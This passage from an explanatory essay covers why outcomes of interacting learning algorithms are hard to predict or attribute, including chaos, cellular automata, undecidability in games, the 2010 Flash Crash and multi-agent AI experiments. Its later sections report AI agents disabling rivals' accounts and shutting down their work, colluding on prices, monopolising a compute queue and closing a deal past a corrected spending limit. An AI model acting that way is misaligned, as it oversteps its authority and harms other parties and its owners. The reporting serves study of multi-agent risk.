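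Here *b* is the first road's share at equilibrium, *a* is how strongly drivers react to differences in cost, and σ is their memory loss. A steady split would benefit all the drivers, and they reach it if *a* is small. If *a* is large enough, they overshoot. Nearly every starting point then leads to a cycle that repeats every two days when *b* lies between (1 − σ)/(2 − σ) and 1/(2 − σ), and traffic is chaotic when *b* lies outside this range.

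Suppose 40% of drivers use the first road at equilibrium. With perfect memory, the range has no width and strong reactions produce chaos. At σ = 0.25, the range runs from 43% to 57%, which excludes 40%, so chaos is still possible but requires much stronger reactions. At σ = 0.5, the range runs from 33% to 67%, which includes 40%, so there is no chaos. Chaos becomes impossible at σ = 1/3, when the range reaches 40%.

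The two-day cycle is easy to predict but bad for drivers, so a regulator who checked only for predictability would miss the problem. With *a* at 35 and σ at 0.5, the formula gives 99% of drivers on the first road one day and almost none the next. The average cost per driver is about twice its equilibrium value.

Chaotic traffic has a predictable average. When σ is 0, the left side of the formula changes by −*a*(*x* − *b*) each day. The left side stays within fixed limits, so over many days the average difference between *x* and *b* approaches zero, and the first road's average share approaches 40%. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2025) proves that this also holds for large populations that mix fast and slow learners. A road planner could forecast next year's average traffic from *b* alone, but not next Tuesday's traffic.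 The average travel time is higher than at equilibrium, because crowded days add more time than quiet days save.

Sato and Crutchfield, in *Coupled Replicator Equations for the Dynamics of Learning in Multiagent Systems*, found that learners can produce cycles and chaos even when their memories decay. Whether learning becomes chaotic also depends on the learning rule. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos (2024), in *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics*, compared three rules that all become replicator dynamics when their steps are very small. In congestion games with larger steps, the rule from biology always converged, the rule based on imitation could be stable, unstable or chaotic, and the standard machine-learning rule almost inevitably became chaotic.

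None of these studies examined algorithms in commercial use, so they show that chaos is possible in such systems but not how common it is. A company could test its own programs by running two copies from slightly different starting states and watching whether the gap between them grows.

### A row of cells with no known shortcut

Chaos limits prediction only when the forecaster does not know the starting state exactly. Stephen Wolfram (2002) argued in *A New Kind of Science* that prediction has a more basic limit. He calls a process *computationally irreducible* if nobody can find its outcome without doing almost as much computation as the process itself. Bedau's definition of weak emergence relies on the same idea.

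Wolfram's examples are *cellular automata*, rows or grids of cells (such as the Game of Life) that all follow the same simple rule. The simplest have a single row of 0s and 1s, and each cell's next value depends on its current value and those of its two neighbors. There are 256 such rules. In Rule 128, a cell is 1 at the next step only if it and both neighbors are 1 now, so a run of 1s loses a cell at each end at every step. This rule is *reducible* because we can calculate, without simulating each step, that a run of 1,001 will disappear after 501 steps.

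Rule 110 is hardly more complicated. A 1 stays 1 unless both its neighbors are 1. A 0 becomes 1 if the cell to its right is 1. Starting from a single 1, with 0s everywhere else, the first seven steps are:

| Step | Cells |
|---|---|
| 0 | 00000001 |
| 1 | 00000011 |
| 2 | 00000111 |
| 3 | 00001101 |
| 4 | 00011111 |
| 5 | 00110001 |
| 6 | 01110011 |
| 7 | 11010111 |

At step 3, for example, the middle 1 of the previous row's 111 turns into a 0 because it had a 1 on each side. The pattern gains one cell on the left at every step, so its width after a million steps can be calculated without running them, but there is no obvious formula for its interior.

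The lack of an obvious formula doesn't prove that none exists, but computer scientists have proved that Rule 110 is *universal*, meaning that it can carry out any computation a computer can if the starting row encodes the right program. Wolfram conjectured this in 1985, and Matthew Cook published a proof in *Universality in Elementary Cellular Automata* (2004), which he had developed while working as Wolfram's assistant. Cook used a very simple computer called a *cyclic tag system*, which has a tape of symbols and a repeating list of words. At each step it removes the first symbol from the tape and, if that symbol was a Y, adds the next word in the list to the end. With the words YYY and N, a tape that starts as Y becomes YYY, then YYN, then YNYYY. As *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) explains, Cook represented the symbols and words by groups of *gliders*, which are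 patterns that travel along the row and change when they collide.

Universality alone doesn't rule out a fast way to predict Rule 110. The obvious method is to simulate every cell that could affect the answer. Finding one cell's state after *t* steps this way takes about *t*² updates, or a trillion for a million steps. A computer with a processor for every cell could update a whole row at once and would need a million rounds.

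Neary and Woods (2006), in *P-completeness of Cellular Automaton Rule 110*, proved that this prediction problem is P-complete. P is the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. A P-complete problem is one of the hardest in P to speed up with many processors, because every other problem in P can be translated into it. If a reasonable number of processors could predict a million steps of Rule 110 in about (log₂ 1,000,000)² ≈ 400 rounds, with similar savings for other lengths, every problem in P could be sped up as drastically. The conjecture that this is impossible is called P ≠ NC, and if it is true, Rule 110 has no such shortcut.

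This is strong evidence against a drastic shortcut, but it is weaker than Wolfram's claim. A method that needed only the square root of *t* rounds, a thousand instead of a million, would be compatible with both the theorem and the conjecture. The theorem also covers all possible starting rows together, so it doesn't show that any particular one is hard, such as the single 1 in the table.

Irreducibility also matters less when a copy can run faster than the original, as with the R pentomino. A copy of two pricing programs that update once a day might run a year's rounds in a fraction of a second, but a copy of trading programs that already run at full speed can't get far ahead of them.

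### Predictable at a coarser scale

In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld (2004) asked whether someone who doesn't need to know every cell can get a less detailed answer with less work. They divided the row of cells into blocks of equal size, gave each block a single value, and looked for a new rule that works on the blocks. The new rule had to be exact, so that summarizing the starting row and then running the new rule gave the same answer as running the original rule and then summarizing the result.

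Their best example is Rule 146, whose behavior looks random. In this rule a cell becomes 1 if it and both neighbors are 1, or if exactly one neighbor is 1 and the cell and the other neighbor are 0. If the cells are grouped in threes, and a block counts as 1 only when all three of its cells are 1, then three steps of Rule 146 have the same effect on the blocks as one step of Rule 128. This is because three 1s in a row can come only from five 1s in a row one step earlier, so solid runs shrink by a cell at each end no matter what happens around them. We can therefore predict that a solid run of 900 cells will be 300 cells long after 300 steps, without simulating the apparently random pattern nearby.

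Israeli and Goldenfeld found a coarser description for 240 of the 256 rules. They found none for the other 16, including Rule 30, and didn't know whether the cause was limited computing power or something deeper. In a longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2005), they argued that almost every cellular automaton has such a description at a large enough scale.

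The number 240 makes their reply look stronger than it is. A coarser description isn't always simpler, since the new rule can be as complicated as the old one. Rule 110 was the only one of the 256 for which they had a proof of irreducibility, and the predictable description they found for it is useless. The pattern 01010 can appear in the starting row but never afterwards, so a description that records only whether each block of five cells is 01010 will be 0 everywhere after the first step. They admitted this was trivial. Another description of Rule 110 replaced the 64 possible blocks of six cells with 63 symbols, which is barely simpler. Rule 146 has a useful coarse description, but nobody had proved it irreducible.

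Their reply does establish that irreducibility is a property of particular questions about a system, not of the system as a whole. Wolfram suspected that very few complicated-looking systems have a shortcut for their full behavior, and that could be true even if most complicated-looking systems have a few predictable features. In practice, it matters whether the feature someone cares about is one of the predictable ones. The average traffic on a road was predictable, and so was the width of the pattern in Rule 110. But a regulator may want to know whether a market will crash on a certain day, and that may not be predictable.

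### Questions that no algorithm can always answer

A yes-or-no question is *undecidable* if no algorithm answers it correctly in every case. The standard example is the *halting problem*, the problem of determining whether a given program will ever stop. Suppose someone claims to have a program H that solves it. We can then write another program, D, that reads the code of any program and uses H to check whether that program would stop if it were given its own code. D runs forever if H outputs yes and stops if H outputs no. When D is given its own code, it therefore stops exactly when H outputs that it won't, so H is wrong about D.

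The halting problem is relevant because learning algorithms can imitate computers. *No-Regret Learning in Games is Turing Complete* (Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras, 2022) proved that the replicator dynamics used for rock-paper-scissors can simulate any Turing machine, the simple model of a computer that mathematicians use to define what is computable. The proof uses a matrix game, in which two players face a fixed table of payoffs. Here both players have the same table and start with the same strategy, so a single list of probabilities describes them both.

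The proof turns the halting problem into a question about *reachability*: if the players start from a given strategy, will their strategies ever enter a given region? For example, one might ask whether they will ever choose a certain move more than 90% of the time. The proof has four main steps:

1. Earlier work by Cardona, Miranda and Peralta-Salas on the mathematics of fluids had produced a set of equations that acts as a universal computer. A point moves over the surface of a sphere in 18 dimensions. Its starting position encodes the program and its input, and it enters a certain region exactly when the program stops with a certain output.
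2. Andrade and colleagues extended the equations to the space around the sphere by adding a term that pulls every path toward it. If *r* is the distance from the center, *r*² changes at the rate 2*r*²(1 − *r*²), so it rises when *r* is below 1 and falls when *r* is above 1. They then shifted the sphere so that all 18 coordinates were positive.
3. In this form, the equations are a special case of a model that ecologists use for populations of competing species.
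4. The same three researchers had already shown how to convert any such model into a matrix game without approximation. The game needs roughly one strategy for every distinct product of variables in the equations. The players' probabilities then follow the same path as the original point, only in different coordinates.

The players' strategies therefore enter the chosen region if and only if the program stops. An algorithm that could answer every reachability question about such games would solve the halting problem, so no such algorithm exists.

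The conversion in the fourth step comes from *Learning in Matrix Games can be Arbitrarily Complex* (2021), which also showed that replicator dynamics can approximate nearly any smooth system, including the equations for the "butterfly effect". The learners in these games have the same no-regret guarantee as the pricing algorithm that settled on $99, but the guarantee evidently does very little to help an observer predict their path.

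### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem is a worst-case result establishing that some games have undecidable questions. Andrade and colleagues point out that particular games or learning rules may not have any. They show that the smallest game with undecidable questions has at most about 1.25 × 10¹⁷ strategies, and they think the true figure is probably much smaller. Still, the proof gives no reason to expect undecidability in a game with 15 prices.

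It also requires exact knowledge of the starting point. There are infinitely many possible inputs, and their starting positions all lie on a sphere of fixed size, so some are arbitrarily close together. An observer with any fixed measurement error can't tell which program the players are running when they start from positions that close.

The theorem also concerns whether the strategies will ever enter this region, with no time limit. That can be undecidable, but whether they will enter it within a year usually isn't, because someone can simulate a year accurately enough to check. Most practical questions about markets or networks have a time limit, so answering them may take a lot of computation, but this theorem doesn't make it impossible.

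Finally, the theorem concerns strategies that change continuously, whereas real programs update in steps. Andrade and colleagues tried to extend it to the *multiplicative weights* algorithm, a step-by-step version of replicator dynamics. They could prove only that the algorithm can imitate a computer for any fixed number of steps, if its own steps are small enough. Their bound on the difference between the two versions grows exponentially with time, and nobody can say beforehand how long a program will need. They left the question of unlimited computation open. Step-by-step learning is not necessarily easier to predict, since larger steps can cause chaos in games where the continuous version converges.

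Any real program also has limited memory. A closed system of deterministic programs with fixed memory has a finite number of states, so it must eventually repeat one and then cycle forever. In principle, one can answer any reachability question by running the system until it repeats a state, but this may take an infeasible amount of computation. Two of the Q-learning sellers described earlier have 6,750 scores between them, and if each score is a 64-bit number, there are 2⁴³²⁰⁰⁰ possible combinations.

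Andrade and colleagues don't prove their conclusion that no algorithm can decide in general whether learning will converge to an equilibrium. They infer it from the undecidability of reachability, because convergence is a special case of reachability. But a special case of an undecidable problem can be decidable. For instance, it is undecidable whether an arbitrary program stops, but easy to decide for programs without loops. The regions in their proof represent the outputs of a computation, and the proof doesn't show that these regions could also be equilibria. The conclusion may still be true, but it needs a separate proof.

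Coarser questions may be easier to answer. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026) conjectures that a reasonably fast algorithm can describe all the *attractors* of replicator dynamics in any game, meaning the sets of strategies where learning ends up. It also conjectures that such an algorithm can determine which attractor the players will approach from a given starting point. Both conjectures are consistent with the undecidability theorem, because knowing the attractor isn't enough to determine whether the players will pass through a particular region on the way to it or while moving around inside it. If both conjectures are true, a forecaster could quickly find out whether two learners will settle down or keep cycling, even in a game where no algorithm can always answer exact questions about their path.

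## Attribution: which part caused the outcome

Chaos and undecidability make forecasting difficult. But even with a complete record of what happened, investigators may be unable to say which component was responsible, because responsibility also depends on what would have happened if one component had acted differently. Under the *but-for* test used by lawyers, an action caused the harm if the harm would not have occurred without it.

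### The Flash Crash of May 6, 2010

Shortly after 2:41 p.m. in New York, US share indices fell 5% or 6% in about four and a half minutes, then recovered over the next fifteen. No news explained it. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from $39.98 to one cent and were back at $39.51 within four minutes.

The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The staffs of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated it together, and Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote their account at length in *The Flash Crash*. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it held. Researchers later identified the company as Waddell & Reed. Each minute,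 the program was set to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, with no limit on price or time.

The rule makes sense if heavy trading means that there are many buyers. But volume also rises when traders pass the same contracts around. Suppose other investors trade 20,000 contracts a minute, and intermediaries resell each contract from the program *k* times within the minute. If the program sells *s* contracts in one minute, then in the next it sells

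0.09 × [20,000 + (1 + *k*)*s*].

With no reselling, the program's sales settle at about 1,980 a minute. If *k* is 5, they settle at about 3,910, although nobody else wants to buy more. If *k* is 11 or higher, sales grow every minute until the program has nothing left to sell.

Contracts did circulate like this at the worst moment. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes the official figures for high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds. In 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the total, but added only about 200 to their holdings. Total volume was therefore about 55,000 contracts, and the program's rule was to sell 9% of that, or almost 5,000 more.

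At 2:45:28 the exchange automatically paused trading for five seconds. By then the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and buy orders remained for fewer than 1,050, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to recover. The program still had about 40,000 contracts to sell, which suggests that its selling alone was not enough to make the market collapse.

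### What the account records revealed

Kirilenko and colleagues had a record of every E-mini trade from May 3 to May 6, including which of more than 15,000 accounts had bought and sold. They used the first three days to identify intermediaries, the accounts that bought and sold all day but never held much. They called the 16 most active ones high-frequency traders and the rest market makers.

The intermediaries' combined holdings did not exceed 6,000 contracts on any of the four days, less than a tenth of what Waddell & Reed wanted to sell. They could hold contracts until a buyer came along but could not replace buyers. While prices fell, long-term sellers sold about 34,000 more contracts than long-term buyers bought.

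The researchers also compared changes in the intermediaries' holdings with changes in the price, second by second. The relationship during the fall was statistically the same as on the previous three days for high-frequency traders, but it changed for market makers.

The high-frequency traders could still be partly to blame even though they followed their normal pattern, in which they tended to buy as prices rose and sell as prices fell. Shortly before the pause, they sold about 2,000 contracts, nearly twice as many as the remaining buy orders could absorb, and prices fell further. A rule that is harmless when there are plenty of buyers can do damage when there are almost none. The fly book's two pricing formulas also stayed the same during its price spiral. Kirilenko and colleagues drew no causal conclusions from their baseline comparison because prices and holdings affect each other.

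### A broken link between markets

According to the regulators, a huge automated sale hit the market when traders were already nervous and buyers were scarce. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, took this to mean that "there was no one culprit", and also blamed bad economic news from Europe (Chilton 2010, *Crash Cart*).

Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in *The flash crash*, proposed that a breakdown in arbitrage also contributed to the crash. Arbitrageurs normally link markets by buying where a price is low and selling where it is high. If a large seller pushes down the E-mini, they buy E-minis and sell SPY, a fund that tracks the same index, so the seller in effect reaches the buyers in both markets. If arbitrage stops, the seller reaches only the buyers in its own market, as Menkveld (2017) explains in *Prices Vibrate Before They Crash*. According to an INSEAD Knowledge article, prices for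 the same stock drifted apart across exchanges just before the crash, and the stocks whose prices diverged first were the first to crash.

Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence suggestive, and the timing supports only part of their explanation. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, date the abrupt fall in the E-mini from about 2:42 and cite Menkveld and Yueshen's estimate that arbitrage broke down at about 2:44:27, a minute before the pause. The breakdown therefore can't have started the fall, though it may have made the last minute before the pause worse. It may also have been partly an effect of the crash. Aldrich and colleagues conjecture that arbitrageurs who kept buying E-minis as prices fell could have reached the limits on how much they were allowed to hold, but this conjecture is about the minutes after the pause, when the largest gaps between the two prices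 appeared.

### The case against Navinder Sarao

Five years after the crash, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in Britain, with *spoofing*, which means placing orders with the intention of canceling them (CFTC, 2015). According to the complaint, Sarao's program displayed four to six very large sell orders at a time and kept them at least three or four price steps from the best offer, where other traders would see them but were unlikely to accept them. On May 6 it allegedly ran for more than two hours before the crash and put close to $200 million of downward pressure on the price. The CFTC alleged that this contributed to an imbalance of orders, which contributed to the conditions that led to the crash.

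Under a proposed settlement described in CFTC (2016), Sarao admitted these allegations, including manipulating the E-mini on May 6, and faced more than $38 million in penalties. He also pleaded guilty to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Navinder Singh Sarao* puts his illegal gains at $12.8 million or more over about five years. He was sentenced in January 2020 to a year of home detention, and the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) still said only that his trades "may have contributed" to the crash.

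Sarao's admissions are good evidence of what he did and intended, but poor evidence of what caused the crash, because he could not have known how thousands of other traders and their programs were responding.

Aldrich and colleagues tried to measure the effect of Sarao's orders from the order book, which lists unexecuted orders as well as trades. Using 34 days of data, they estimated how the price changed in the five seconds after 2,400 more contracts, the typical size of Sarao's orders, appeared on the sell side. At the price levels Sarao used, the estimated fall was 0.0135 basis points (a basis point is a hundredth of a percent), compared with the E-mini's fall of about 500 basis points in the crash. They concluded that the crash would probably have happened without Sarao's orders, and that nobody could have foreseen the orders having such an effect.

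This is strong evidence that such orders usually have very little effect, but weaker evidence about May 6, because an average over 34 days may not apply to a market that is running out of buyers. Aldrich and colleagues concede that some programs may have reacted to the imbalance in a way that drove ordinary traders out of the market, and that nobody can disprove this afterwards. The order book contains every order but not the rules that produced it, and analysts had no access to those rules.

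Many accounts credit the five-second pause for the recovery, but there is another possible explanation. Aldrich and colleagues found that some trades in SPY had been reaching the public price feed late since 2:42:45, without a label marking them as late. By 2:46:18 the delay had grown to 90 seconds, the point at which the rules required a label, and the market recovered at around the same time. Trading programs may have withdrawn because they received conflicting prices and returned once the labels appeared. But the late reports could also have been a harmless result of heavy trading, and the researchers left the question open.

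### How one seller's share of the blame can vary

A simulation by Aldrich and colleagues can show how much responsibility for a crash depends on who else is trading. At each turn, either an ordinary participant or one of two fast traders acts. The fast traders sell if the price has just dropped by at least two price steps and buy if it has just risen by as much. The researchers counted a run as a crash if the price moved by more than 5% within about a minute. They ran each setting 100 times, first with balanced trading and then with extra selling pressure to represent Waddell & Reed.

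| Turns taken by ordinary participants | Crashes without the large seller | Crashes with the large seller | Share of the latter due to the seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0 | 2 | 100% |
| 70% | 11 | 22 | 50% |
| 50% | 53 | 68 | 22% |
| 10% | 80 | 92 | 13% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 100 | 0% |

The last column is the increase in crashes divided by the number of crashes with the seller. This calculation assumes that extra selling never prevents a crash, and with 100 runs per setting it gives only a rough estimate, especially in the first row. The seller behaves the same way in every row, yet it accounts for all the crashes in one market and none in another. The model is deliberately crude, so we can't use it to determine which row was closest to the real market on May 6.

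### The Treasury market on October 15, 2014

When the market for US government bonds, or Treasuries, swung sharply on October 15, 2014, investigators had nothing to start from comparable to the enormous order in the Flash Crash. Between 9:33 and 9:45 a.m., the yield on the ten-year bond (its annual return at the current price) fell by 16 basis points and then rebounded. Its range for the whole day was 37 basis points. Only three daily moves since 1998 had been larger, and each had followed a major policy announcement.

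Staff from the U.S. Treasury (2015) and four other agencies examined trading records that identified the participants in the most active parts of the market. They reported that "no single cause is apparent in the data". Weak retail sales figures came out at 8:30, but the surprise was modest and the swing came more than an hour later. Several large trades preceded the swing, but they were not unusual in size, and the staff found no sign that any large trade or order had directly caused the volatility during those 12 minutes. Participants' overall positions also changed little during the swing.

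The staff did find several conditions that probably contributed. In the hour before the swing, banks and trading firms had sharply reduced the amounts they offered to buy or sell. A flood of canceled orders had slowed the futures exchange's computers just before the swing, and during it more trades than usual had the same firm on both sides. The staff did not know whether the cancellations or these self-trades had anything to do with the swing.

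This event illustrates opacity after the fact better than the Flash Crash does, because investigators could not even settle on a main trigger. But the staff called their findings preliminary and their data incomplete, and they had transaction records rather than working copies of the programs. There may have been a cause that these records were not detailed enough to reveal.

### When an outcome needs several parts at once

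Some disputes would remain even if investigators had a copy of every program. Suppose two programs, A and B, lose $1 million when they run together but nothing when either runs without the other. Removing either program would have prevented the whole loss. By the but-for test, each is therefore responsible for the full $1 million, and the amounts attributed to them add up to twice the loss. The AWS outage had this structure, since the live record was deleted only because one Enactor was slow and another ran its clean-up.

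The *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation, avoids this double counting. It adds the components one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one contributes when it joins. For two components, A's share is

½ [*v*(A) − *v*(nobody)] + ½ [*v*(A and B) − *v*(B)],

where *v* is the loss that a given set of components causes. If A joins first, it adds nothing. If it joins second, it adds $1 million. Its share is therefore $500,000, and so is B's.

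The shares now add up to the actual loss, but very different mechanisms give the same answer:

| Mechanism | Loss with A alone | Loss with B alone | Loss with both | Shapley shares | Loss after removing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both are necessary | $0 | $0 | $1 million | Half each | $0 |
| Either is enough | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million | Half each | $1 million |
| Each does half the damage | $500,000 | $500,000 | $1 million | Half each | $500,000 |

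An insurer could use the equal shares to divide a bill. But the shares do not show which row applies, and an engineer needs to know that to prevent another loss.

The shares also depend on what "removing" a component means. In the fly book case, if removing a seller's program means that the seller leaves the price alone, neither program causes a spiral without the other, and each gets half the blame. If it means that the seller matches the rival's price exactly, bordeebook's program gets all the blame. Prices would have drifted down if bordeebook had matched profnath, whereas they would have risen by 27% a round, slightly faster than they really did, if profnath had matched bordeebook. Both calculations are correct, and the records can't show which alternative is right.

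The calculation also quickly becomes impractical. The 16 high-frequency traders alone have 65,536 possible combinations, and the trading record covers only the one that occurred, so investigators would have to simulate the rest.

### Finding the culprit in a team of LLM agents

LLM agents write their messages in ordinary language, which might make it easier to assign blame in a team of agents than in a market. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested this on failures by 127 teams, whose tasks included finding information on the web. Three experts read the logs of 184 failures and labeled the agent responsible for each one and the step where it made its decisive error.

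An error counts as decisive if correcting it, and adjusting the later steps to fit, would have turned the failure into a success. If several errors qualify, the blame goes to the earliest. Suppose a search agent reports the wrong year and a checking agent approves it. Correcting either step would have made the answer right, but under this rule only the search agent is to blame, whereas under the Shapley value the two agents share the blame equally. The developer might do better to improve the checking agent, which could then catch other errors too.

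The experts spent 84 hours on the labels. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own judgments and had to settle some disagreements by discussion.

Zhang and colleagues then asked LLMs to find the same agents and steps. An LLM either read the whole log at once, went through it step by step until it found an error, or repeatedly chose which half of the log contained the error. These are the average accuracies for GPT-4o, over automatically generated and hand-built teams, with and without access to the correct answer to the task:

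| Method | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Random guessing | 20.6% | 11.6% |

Reading the whole log at once was the best way to find the agent responsible for a failure, but no method was much better than guessing at finding the step where it went wrong. In the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, accuracy on the step was close to zero. The LLMs were more useful for spotting patterns across many failures. All three methods identified which agent in the hand-built team made decisive errors most often, which could help a developer decide what to improve first.

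These figures don't show what models can do in late 2026. The study's reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, did not consistently beat GPT-4o, and all three are now far behind the best models. Newer models should find more of the errors in agents' logs, as one did with the Claude Code bug, but they can't remove the ambiguity in the labels. In the example, a model that understood the failure perfectly would still lose a point for blaming the checking agent, because that answer disagrees with the labeling convention.

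Rerunning the task would be a more direct test than asking a model or an expert to judge the log. A developer who controls the whole team can return it to the moment before a suspected error, substitute a correct action, and let the agents continue. Because agents vary from run to run, this takes many repetitions. If the team succeeds in 14 of 20 runs with the correction and 5 of 20 without it, the error probably mattered, but something else is also causing failures. Investigators of the Flash Crash could not do this because they lacked the traders' programs and could not rerun the decisions of the people trading that afternoon.

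## Populations of AI agents with many owners

A developer can rerun a task that a team of agents failed only if the developer controls every agent. If the agents belong to several companies, no one can reset them all to the same point in time, and usually no one can read all their logs. Their joint behavior can be opaque even when it is simple, because each owner has only part of the record.

### Where a company's view ends

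The Gradient Institute's framework, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, sorts deployments by how much governance the agents share. One organization may govern all the agents, several may agree on common rules, or the agents may interact on the open internet with no common authority. An organization that governs every agent can log, restrict or stop any of them. Once another organization joins, each organization's logs, identity checks and permissions cover only its own agents.

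One of the framework's examples is a company whose purchasing agent spends several days negotiating with a supplier's agent over server hardware. The company authorizes $20,000 by mistake, then corrects the limit to $10,000 in its own system. But the agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes the deal above the corrected limit. The supplier's agent could not see the correction, and the buyer can't cancel the deal alone. Anyone who compared the two companies' records would spot the problem at once, but neither company has both sets.

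To join such records, companies need a common way to identify agents and their owners, and a log that nobody can secretly alter. Each company can also sign the record of what its own agents did, which commits the company to that account but doesn't prove the account is true. Even accurate logs can mislead if the agents use words differently. Suppose both logs give a deadline of Friday, but the seller's agent means the day the goods leave the warehouse and the buyer's agent means the day they arrive. The logs would show that the agents agreed on a deadline when they hadn't.

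Other problems appear only in the records of a whole population. Suppose an energy company cuts its price slightly, and thousands of households' shopping agents switch to it. The company responds to the surge by raising its price, so the agents all move to the next-cheapest supplier, which then raises its price too. Each household's log would show a series of sensible switches, but not that the household's agent was helping to cause the price swings.

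Such problems may still be uncommon. The companies that the Gradient Institute consulted in mid-2026 mostly used agents for internal work or narrow customer-service tasks, and they rarely connected agents on purpose. Pactum's agents negotiate with Walmart's suppliers, for example, but people still negotiate for the suppliers. Agents can also make contact without being connected on purpose. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a 2026 episode in which OpenAI agents working on separate tasks found and messaged one another.

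*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, considers what might happen if agents trade mainly with each other. It calls a set of linked markets for agents a "sandbox economy", whose *permeability* is how much events inside and outside it can affect each other. A sandbox needs some permeability to be useful to people, but a very permeable one could pass its failures on to them. The paper recommends building in safeguards beforehand, because agents can make thousands of decisions before a person can react. Low permeability limits the damage from a failure but doesn't make the cause clearer. An operator that controls entry to a market could also require every agent to use a common log, which would help to limit the damage and identify the cause.

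### What agents do when they know only part of the situation

Agents can have the same difficulty as their owners. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a direct test in which groups of four agents discussed two options, such as two job candidates, and then voted. The facts that all four agents knew favored the wrong option, and only one agent knew each of the facts that should have decided the matter. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups on the other models. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right, so most of the errors came from dividing the information rather than from the difficulty of the choice.

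*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, lists unequal access to information among seven factors that make failures between agents more likely. It groups the failures into three types. In *miscoordination*, agents with compatible goals fail to work together. In *conflict*, they fail because their goals differ. In *collusion*, they cooperate in a way that harms others. Anthropic's experiments produced examples of all three.

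In a test of miscoordination, teams of up to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a computer game in a shared codebase, and all the games were bad. The 80-agent teams running on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes, respectively, but merged few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Agents running on Opus 4.8 or Mythos Preview avoided conflicts mainly by not editing the same files as their teammates. Only agents running on Sonnet 5 edited many of the same files and still merged most of their changes.

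In the conflict experiment, three copies of a model were told to convert the same program from Python to another language, but each had a different target language and none knew at first that the others existed. With every model tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts and wrote programs that repeatedly shut down their rivals' work. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times per model. Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98% of runs, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

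The goals were incompatible, so seeing each other's instructions would not have removed the conflict, but it would have shown the agents that their rivals were also following orders and that the people who gave those orders needed to choose a language. In the successful runs, agents often worked this out and asked a person to intervene. Agents with different owners might find that harder, since there may be no person with authority over all of them.

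Sellers that could not message each other colluded by matching prices to the penny through a public listing board. Similar collusion had appeared in other LLM pricing experiments.

*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a different kind of cooperation, among agents queuing for a computer. Three agents, A, B and C, each had a job with a six-hour stage and a four-hour stage. The first 20 hours of computer time cost $30 an hour, and after that the price rose to $150, which none of them could afford. An agent that had just finished a stage could move one other agent to the front of the queue. In four of six trials, A used this power after its first stage, and each time it moved C to the front. When the move was free, A and C tended to take turns until they had used all 20 cheap hours, and B finished neither stage.

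Huang and colleagues count this as a monopoly and a failure, and it was certainly bad for B, but nobody would have finished if the agents had kept to the original order. Their first stages would have taken 18 hours, leaving too little cheap time for anyone's second stage. Twenty hours is enough for at most two complete jobs, and the alliance finished two. B's owner could see only that B kept losing its place, so they could not have told whether the queue was unfair or there was simply too little time for everyone.

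### Acting alike without communicating

Agents can also act together without any contact. In an early version of Anthropic's game experiment, 30 agents running on one model started at the same time, and 18 of them gave their copy of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". This was harmless, but the same tendency can overload a shared resource. When agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and couldn't coordinate, they sent requests up to 30 times a second. In one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. Anthropic expects agents to behave less uniformly in practice, since they will have different instructions and run on different models.

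Different models can share the same bias. In Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market in which customers' agents dealt with businesses' agents, every model tested strongly favored the first offer it received. Replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage of offering better quality. A slow seller could lose most of its customers and be unable to find the reason in its own log.

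Common inputs can have the same effect. *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (2026) describes groups of four agents that had to decide at random whether to take part in something. With private random numbers, two of the models did about as well as four independent choosers would. With shared or structured inputs, such as identification codes that began with the same digits, their losses were 3.5 to 6.9 times those of independent choosers. The result is encouraging because giving each agent its own random number is easy, but the owners have to know that their agents face the same choice.

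Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, estimates how much independence remains when many investors take advice from a few models. If *N* agents' views have an average correlation of ρ, they are equivalent to

*N*_eff = *N* / [1 + (*N* − 1)ρ]

independent decision-makers. At a correlation of 0.5, ten agents are worth 1.8 independent ones, and a million are worth 2.0. Adding more clients therefore makes almost no difference.

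Kohli calculates the correlation from three quantities:

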